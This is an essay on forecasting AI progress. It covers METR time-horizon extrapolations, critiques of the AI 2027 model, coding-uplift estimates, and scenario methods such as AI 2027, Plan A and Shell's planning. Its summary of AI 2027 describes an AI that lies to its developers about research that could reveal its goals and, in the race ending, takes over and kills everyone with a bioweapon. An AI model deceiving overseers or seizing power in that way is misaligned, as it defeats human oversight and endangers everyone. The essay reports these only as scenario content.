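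METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025. The choice between these rates changes a forecast by years. The best model of early 2025 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, is 9.4 doublings beyond that. AI would reach it in the second half of 2030 if each doubling took seven months, and in late 2027 if each took three and a half.

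Results since then are closer to the faster rate. In May 2026 METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is 3.6 doublings in a little over a year, or one every 3.7 months, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

An extrapolation can also show what a survey answer implies. Just before the Mythos result, the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and asked when it would reach eight hours. That takes 2.4 doublings, so even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' median requires a severe slowdown, though respondents may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow.

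Forecasters disagree about the threshold at which the extrapolation should stop. In the model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland assumed that an AI able to replace the programmers at an AI company would need a horizon of ten years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic assumed six weeks. That difference is a factor of 80, which moves the forecast by 22 months at the faster rate and almost four years at the slower. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and definite scoring, which much real work lacks. Long tasks are expensive to write and time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

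### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of that model, after reading its code. The main complaint concerned the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, *n* doublings take

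4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The limit depends on the 10% figure, and would be 56 months at 8% or 30 months at 15%. Yet the forecasters entered 10% as a fixed number, with no uncertainty and little argument for it.

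titotal also tested the model against the past. The model included a speedup from AI helping with research, and run backwards it implied that this help had made progress in 2025 at least 60% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The data could not settle the curve's shape either. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

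The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, which used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores, but the simulation instead used ranges of dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the team had shared as the forecast's trajectory did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty and promised to correct the write-up. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Lifland first wrote that the criticism would not change their median much, but later said it might. In a revised model, prepared before the critique appeared, he treated the 10% figure as uncertain and got dates a year or two later. titotal thought the revised model still lacked a good reason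 for the curve.

titotal declined to offer another forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. This is good advice where such plans exist, but a funder choosing between three-year and fifteen-year grants has to give some weight to each range of dates. The critique is more damaging to the claim that an explicit model exposes its assumptions. This one did so only for someone willing to read the code, and most people saw a graph.

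The version of his model that Lifland was using gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his personal median at 2030 to allow for flaws he had not found. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to right. Testing each curve on data not used to fit it can partly address the problem of curve shapes. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including METR's time horizon. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These results support a faster recent trend, but they cannot show that a curve will hold outside the range of the data.

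### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model tracks effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In this model, as effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding at AI companies, and later more of the choosing of which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Faster research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and how much computing power the experiments need.

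In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a delay to the loop, because a better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a new model with it. This lowered its estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are. The group also changed how it estimates the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Its earlier method relied on estimating what time horizon would be enough, but the group concedes that perhaps no finite horizon is enough. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue.

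A simplified version of the uplift method fits on one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and a final uplift of 20x. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19. That is log₂(19), or 4.25 doublings, which take about 21 months and end in May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

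| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.89 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the final uplift from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. This is the method's advantage over time horizons, where a disagreement about the threshold can change the date by years. The present uplift matters much more than the final one, and nobody knows it well. The 1.04x figure is the low end of the range that a METR study found, 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought the result too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and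 Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The 4x figure is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026.

The 3.5-month doubling time is also based on reports from Anthropic's employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

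People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. The AI Futures Project answers that a constant bias would barely change the growth rate. But its two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the other is a geometric mean from a later survey.

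Another problem with the milestone is that an AI could make programmers twenty times faster and still need them for some small, essential part of the job. No company would then give them up. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The simple formula doesn't treat it separately, so any allowance for it has to be included in the choice of 20.

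All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his own uplift figures. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the full model was too confident, so he lowered its 70% for January 2030 to 60%.

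### Evidence of acceleration in late 2026

The feedback loop was mostly conjecture until outsiders could look for it inside a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

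Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

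Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If computation is growing as fast as before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause. Algorithmic progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, today's figure must be higher, perhaps 10 times.

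That figure is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x from three months before. With 10x, the simple formula leaves only 1.1 doublings and gives an Automated Coder in about April 2027. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's estimate covers all research labour at one company and Kokotajlo's covered only coding. But if Cotra is even nearly right, the May 2028 estimate is out of date. Her result depends on METR's factor of two and on the assumption, made for simplicity, that labour and computing power are equally important.

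Some readers doubt that AI caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments opened that year, responded to METR's assessment by noting that the pace of OpenAI's models had doubled in a similar way in 2024. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that doubling, which is usually explained by the training of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, for the same reason, and Anthropic did so later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasting because a new training method gives a single gain, while automated research should keep adding to the pace.

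OpenAI's data led to a similar dispute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI had published on how well 13 models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code before any further training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and when it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once, using a large stock of idle computing power. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should expect the faster rate to be temporary.

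### Estimates at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project had published no new timelines update by late November, but its members' views had changed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo said that the full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, for which his median in April had been mid-2028. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

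| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
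| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts have different milestones and conditions. An Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050 without either forecast being wrong, if the last human advantages outside coding take decades to disappear. The panel also answered before METR's assessment came out.

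Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same public evidence as Kokotajlo but gives the latest date of anyone who spoke in November. He doubts that better AI can keep improving AI research when computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. An intelligence explosion would require this feedback to continue through improvements of many powers of ten, and he thinks the evidence for that is too weak. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The METR findings are compatible with both estimates, because a feedback loop could double the pace at one company and still soon run short of computing power. Both men told Patel that the gap mattered less than it seemed, because even a 20% chance within about two years required a plan.

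## The case for writing one detailed path

A predicted date for the automation of AI research leaves open who will automate it first and how everyone else will respond. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project try to answer such questions by writing out one possible future in order, with dates and numbers, and asking at each step what would happen next.

### What the writer learns

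People who argue about the future of AI often use abstract terms such as "fast takeoff" or "multipolar world" (one in which several groups have powerful AI). Two people can both expect a fast takeoff but picture quite different events. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo told Collier (2026) that such people could clear up some of the confusion by exchanging stories. He also finds that writing out a possibility changes how likely he thinks it is. Sometimes each step makes sense and he takes the idea more seriously, and sometimes the story has plot holes he cannot fix. He recommends the exercise as a complement to probability forecasts.

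Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. While working at OpenAI, he wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company begins an intelligence explosion and its competitors are a couple of months behind. As he worked through the story, it occurred to him for the first time that the competitors would start calling for regulation and transparency, because they no longer had a lead to protect. This shows that writing a scenario can turn up good questions, but not that the answers are right or that he would have learned less by spending the same time on a list of questions.

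Writing a detailed path also makes forecasters accountable. If two people each write even a page with dates on it, they can find where their scenarios diverge and later see whose was closer to what happened. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which everyone writes for three hours, then tapes the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast events unfold in them. He thinks many experts avoid doing this in public because nobody can criticise them for a forecast they never wrote down.

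### *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's first well-known scenario grew out of a workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. Some participants described a day in the life of an invented character, but he wrote a history with dates, then spent about two months working half-time to expand it. The researcher Buck Shlegeris had asked for a similar story that gave the size of the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion.

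For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, then wrote 2023 as a continuation, and so on to 2026. He wanted to work forward in time rather than start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, as novelists usually do.

In the story, chatbots become popular in 2022 but remain erratic, and hype peaks the next year. By 2024 the United States and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips. In 2025 AI systems match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. By then the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Enough of these predictions came close to the truth that Kokotajlo became well known as a forecaster.

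He openly admitted that he was guessing. At several points he thought the next step in his story was implausible, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and asked anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out more accurate.

A writer who works year by year, picking the most likely continuation at each step, can miss the most likely story overall, however careful they are. Suppose next year brings either a boom (60%) or a slump (40%). A boom could lead to any of five equally likely outcomes, while a slump leads to one particular outcome 90% of the time. The writer chooses the boom and then one of its five outcomes, a story with a 12% chance. The slump followed by its most likely outcome has a 36% chance. Going back to the beginning or writing several branches partly fixes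 this.

### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, which limited what he could publish, and the promised continuation did not appear until after he left. About five people worked full-time for more than half a year on the new project, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to its introduction, they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the result away and did it again.

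For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI in the story speeds up AI research, so extending those trends is no longer enough. For that period they relied on models of timelines and takeoff, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games like those armies use to rehearse a war.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the company's best programmers and China has stolen a copy. Each player takes a role, such as a government or a company, and pursues its goals. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some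 include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

The games are useful because a player who is about to lose will look for a way out, whereas a lone author can make a character passive when the plot needs it. In one game, somebody proposed that the superhuman AIs design a working lie detector. The Chinese and American leaders could then test each other's officials every day for signs of cheating, which made a treaty far more credible. The president also used the device to check his subordinates' loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. The organisers hadn't considered any of this. They took ideas from the games but did not copy any game's plot.

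Still, the games are weak evidence about what would really happen. The players are guessing how a president would behave, and every game starts after the superhuman programmer exists and the theft has happened, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024, including specialists in AI governance and technical work. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it livelier. The political parts had the least support. An early draft had California passing an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that never became law. The group asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance as the winner. Kokotajlo advises readers not to give that choice much weight.

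### The story and its two endings

The main company in *AI 2027* is an invented American firm called OpenBrain, with other firms three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. *AI 2027* measures this help with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that can do all its coding, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because experiments take time and extra coding helps less and less. As the AI takes over the rest of the research, the multiplier rises to 25 and then to 250, when a year's worth of research takes about a day and a half.

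China, short of chips, steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. Later that year OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could have revealed its true goals. The news leaks and causes an outcry. OpenBrain and senior defence officials must decide whether to continue or return to a weaker model, with China a few months behind and their own power at stake. The story splits at this decision, and the AI Futures Project summarises what follows.

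In the race ending, development continues. The AI performs superbly on tests, and the government spreads it through the military and the civil service. The AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots, and once it has enough of them to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the government merges the leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials, which happens to use its power fairly well. China's AI does not act as its makers intended, and the committee makes a deal with it by giving it resources in deep space.

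The authors wrote the race ending first, then wrote the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises. They recommended neither ending. They also did not expect events to keep to the schedule, since 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. In his introduction to the scenario for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures.

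Critics could disagree with particular steps in *AI 2027*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* called the race ending the only realistic path and said that the slowdown ending contained "wildly optimistic miracles". It also doubted that one company could stay so far ahead, since researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties. In the comments, one of the scenario's authors conceded that over the previous six months the race had come to look closer than the scenario depicted. A vaguer forecast might not have drawn that correction, because it would not have given the leading company's advantage in months.

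### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project turned the method into a test for other people's proposals. It argued that anyone proposing a policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, and it listed the faults that trying to write one can uncover.

Some proposals turn out to be slogans when written out in detail. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may have no idea which countries would vote on what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Governments might plan to retrain workers displaced by AI because workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. A writer who follows those workers through a story with human-level AI soon has to explain why the AI does not learn the new jobs too.

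A third fault is to stop at the goal. Many American strategies aim to beat China to advanced AI, and the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks "Then what?" Suppose the United States wins by a year. It could spend the year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence or enjoying the economic growth. These options lead to very different futures, and a strategy that ends at winning the race doesn't specify which to pursue.

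The fourth fault is to assume that people will ignore their own interests. Countries that sign a treaty on AI, for example, will probably look for ways around it. The essay recommends asking at each point whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently, given what everyone else is doing. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and that a public insult might change American policy even if it changed nobody's interests. The essay allows for irrational behaviour as long as the writer gives a reason for it. That answers the objection in principle, but it leaves writers a lot of freedom, because they can explain any odd decision by a leader's temperament.

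The group found an example of the fifth fault, inconsistency, in its own scenario. In the story, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman programmer. When the writers reached the pause, they noticed that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now. A list of recommendations could have included both "agree to a pause" and "develop verification" without anyone noticing that the second had to come years before the first.

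Last, a proposal can miss the main problem. The essay takes a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause and places it in the world of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's AI is making research 50 times faster and may be disloyal, and a Chinese company is two months behind. The prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect what OpenBrain does next. The essay acknowledges that the law might do more good in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, or as one small part of a larger package. The test has then shifted the argument from the law to which future is more likely. The essay counts that as a benefit, but it means a policy can fail the test simply because the person writing the story expects a different future.

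Passing this test does not mean a plan should be accepted. The essay compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject hopeless plans without having to accept the rest. The authors also warn that a writer can become too attached to one story. A policy should work in many others as well.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The group then applied the test to a plan of its own, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who interviewed Kokotajlo for the Lawfare podcast, presented the plan as an example of scenario scrutiny. The story starts from a world much like that of *AI 2027*.

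The scenario's one fixed assumption is that the United States makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as they plausibly would, and try to thwart America when that suits them. Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains this arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

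In the story, several alarming incidents in the late 2020s convince the US president that AI is out of control, but advisers warn that China would overtake the US if it slowed down alone. So the president proposes joint rules. China accepts because it shares some of these fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They begin with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. Nearly all of these companies and factories are under the influence of one government or the other. Inspectors ensure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. The two governments then trace existing chips through sales records, and look for data centres by their size and electricity use. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them. All these chips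 go to data centres that the other side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

He also named four principles behind the deal:

1. Buy time, by keeping AI research at a steady pace and preventing an intelligence explosion.
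2. Make AI research public, though customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the plan's "beating heart", because governments decide what to restrict by looking at one another's research.
3. Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up and no small group has a monopoly.
4. Keep the deal reversible. Computing power goes on growing while the deal lasts, so if it collapsed, a new race would be much faster than the old one. The signatories therefore agree that the data centres built since the deal would be destroyed in that event.

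The two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let AI improve under a shared limit in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They use those AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence with the goals its makers intend.

The authors also explain why they do not recommend waiting fifty years. Treaties decay, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China or America might be running a secret project on the missing 1.5% of chips, and by the authors' calculation such a project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI would eventually no longer need a data centre that inspectors can find. Alexander adds that the date 2040 was chosen partly to suit the story. If the researchers had not solved the problem by then,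 the plan would let the pause continue.

Even so, life changes fast. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy. The countries in the story also agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, because if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could crush its rival.

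More than a dozen supplements give the reasoning on matters such as verification, secret projects, economics and AI alignment, so someone who doubts the 98.5% can look up where it came from. The day after publication, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post listed research still needed on whether the plan was feasible or even desirable.

### Objections to Plan A

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement praised the scenario's detail but thought its main political assumptions were unstated. By 2028, American leaders in the story see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem, as people in AI safety do. The reader argued that most politicians see them as separate. The reader also asked why the government does not take over the AI companies, arguing that it has the legal powers to do so, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised a takeover would offer voters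 more than any rival.

The assumption that America acts wisely largely covers the first point. Kokotajlo's third principle bears on the second, since he thinks it dangerous for one president to control all the strongest AI. That is a reason for a government not to take over the companies, but it doesn't make a takeover unlikely. The plan as a whole has the same problem, because its authors ask other people to show that every actor has a motive for what the story requires, then exempt the American government. Any recommendation has to assume that its recipient might follow it, but this one assumes that a president, Congress, courts and agencies, under pressure from companies and voters, will all be sensible at once for more than a decade. Alexander grants that readers may be sceptical. In the story, this happens because trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians see where each policy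 would lead.

The authors don't think the plan is likely. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives, so the low odds alone are not an objection, but they would be if pursuing it drew effort away from something more achievable.

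America's willingness to sign is at least as doubtful as China's, since the country in the lead gives up more by accepting a tie. Kokotajlo replies that the leading country has its own reasons to want a deal. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and no president could use them to become a dictator, but he thinks superintelligence could turn on the country that built it and could let a president become a dictator. He cites the Second World War as a precedent for working with an enemy, since American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. But both countries were already fighting Germany, whereas an AI deal would require political leaders to see the danger as just as real before AI has done comparable harm.

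Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, criticised the plan's view of the world in terms that the authors found "heavy on sneering". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), they deny wanting to impose one alignment method on every company and reject his suggestion that they see only three possible results of advanced AI: lost jobs, permanent domination by one power and human extinction. They say they wrote the plan to make a peaceful world with many centres of power more likely.

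*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raised some objections that accepted the AI Futures Project's assumptions and others that did not. One dispute was over how much the international rules should settle in advance. An author replied for the project that the team had debated this and preferred a loose arrangement, with public research and the threat to destroy new data centres, while countries handled the rest case by case. The author invited critics to propose a better structure. This is a fair answer to someone who wants a different treaty, but less satisfying to someone who doubts that there is a treaty at all, because countries that must bargain over each new limit could fall out over any of them.

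Other readers worried about the hidden chips. One, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, asked whether the estimate allowed for a secret project that found a radically better, more brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements that need far less computing power than the leading companies use have been rare. But the plan has millions of expert-level AIs at work in the 2030s, and nobody knows how often they would make such a discovery.

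A detailed path may also fail to reach or persuade its audience. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that much of Plan A was too strange to persuade politicians. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), expected that most people would never read it and would remember only a few points, such as slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. Those are the kind of abstract proposals that the authors wanted to replace. The detail may still have been useful to the authors, who had to work out the order of events, and to the critics who read the supplements.

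In the story, the United States does not slow down alone, for fear that China would take the lead. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about this important step. He told Rodriguez he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China.

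## The case for writing several contrasting futures

Scenario planners write several contrasting futures and check how a plan would do in each. They argue that under deep uncertainty, when people don't know even the range of possible outcomes, any single best guess is probably wrong. For example, a government that had prepared only for the story in *AI 2040* would, in Kokotajlo's later view, have prepared for the wrong first move.

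Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, made the best-known case against relying on one forecast. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that forecasts are often accurate and thought this made them dangerous. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change, which is when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack advised companies to make uncertainty part of their reasoning, and did not think hiring better forecasters would help.

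### From RAND to Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. Two nuclear powers had never fought each other, so he had no past cases to forecast from. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which later offered the method to large companies. The historian Andersson (2020) recounts in *Ghost in a Shell* that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in a Hudson exercise in 1967. It gave them two pictures of the year 2000. In one, free trade and growth continued. In Shell's version of the other, governments took control of energy and the oil companies declined as the coal companies had.

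Wack first tried the method at Shell's French subsidiary. He built four scenarios from two questions: whether France would have much or little natural gas, and whether it would open up its oil market. The scenarios led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. A later set for Shell's top managers varied taxes on oil, economic growth and competition from coal and nuclear power, but the managers could find nothing in it to act on.

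His team then looked at why each country produced oil. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but could not usefully spend much more money, while Indonesia needed money but lacked the reserves. No major exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had a reason to keep raising output as fast as the West wanted. Wack called such facts predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to appear. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can tell that the water will reach Benares about a week later.

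In September 1972 Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies broke down in 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. In the B family, supplies remained sufficient. The planners wrote the B scenarios mainly to show optimistic managers how much they were assuming. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters pumping oil they did not want to sell, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries in any one region at 30%. If the chances in four regions were independent, the chance of sufficient discoveries in all four would be below 1%.

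The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the A scenarios had placed it. Wack had identified the right kind of crisis and given a good reason for it. But he reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on the 1972 presentations in the months after they were given. He concluded that a planner's job was to change how managers pictured the world, and that a well-made document would not do this by itself.

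Later accounts have been more generous, with the management magazine strategy+business crediting scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to the crisis of 1973, the second price shock of 1979, the oil collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. A 2013 article in Harvard Business Review says that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. These two views are hard to reconcile, and the list of successes leaves out any scenarios that came to nothing. Andersson regards much of the story as myth-making. She notes that a 1967 BP study had also foreseen that the exporters' cartel OPEC might restrict supply. She also concluded from Shell's archives that the company used its scenarios to influence governments and the public, as well as to prepare itself. Wack's own article describes briefing the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, though he thought they would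 react only after the crisis had begun.

### How the British government built its scenarios

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science applied a more systematic version of the method to AI. It started with critical uncertainties, factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) used five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and whether countries cooperate. With two extreme outcomes for each, there were 32 possible futures.

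The office reduced this number by morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of the factors' values and strikes out those that make no sense. Analysts can check the factors two at a time instead of reading all 32 futures. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of extremes, so there are 40 pairings to check. Rejecting one removes the eight futures that contain it. The checks left 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

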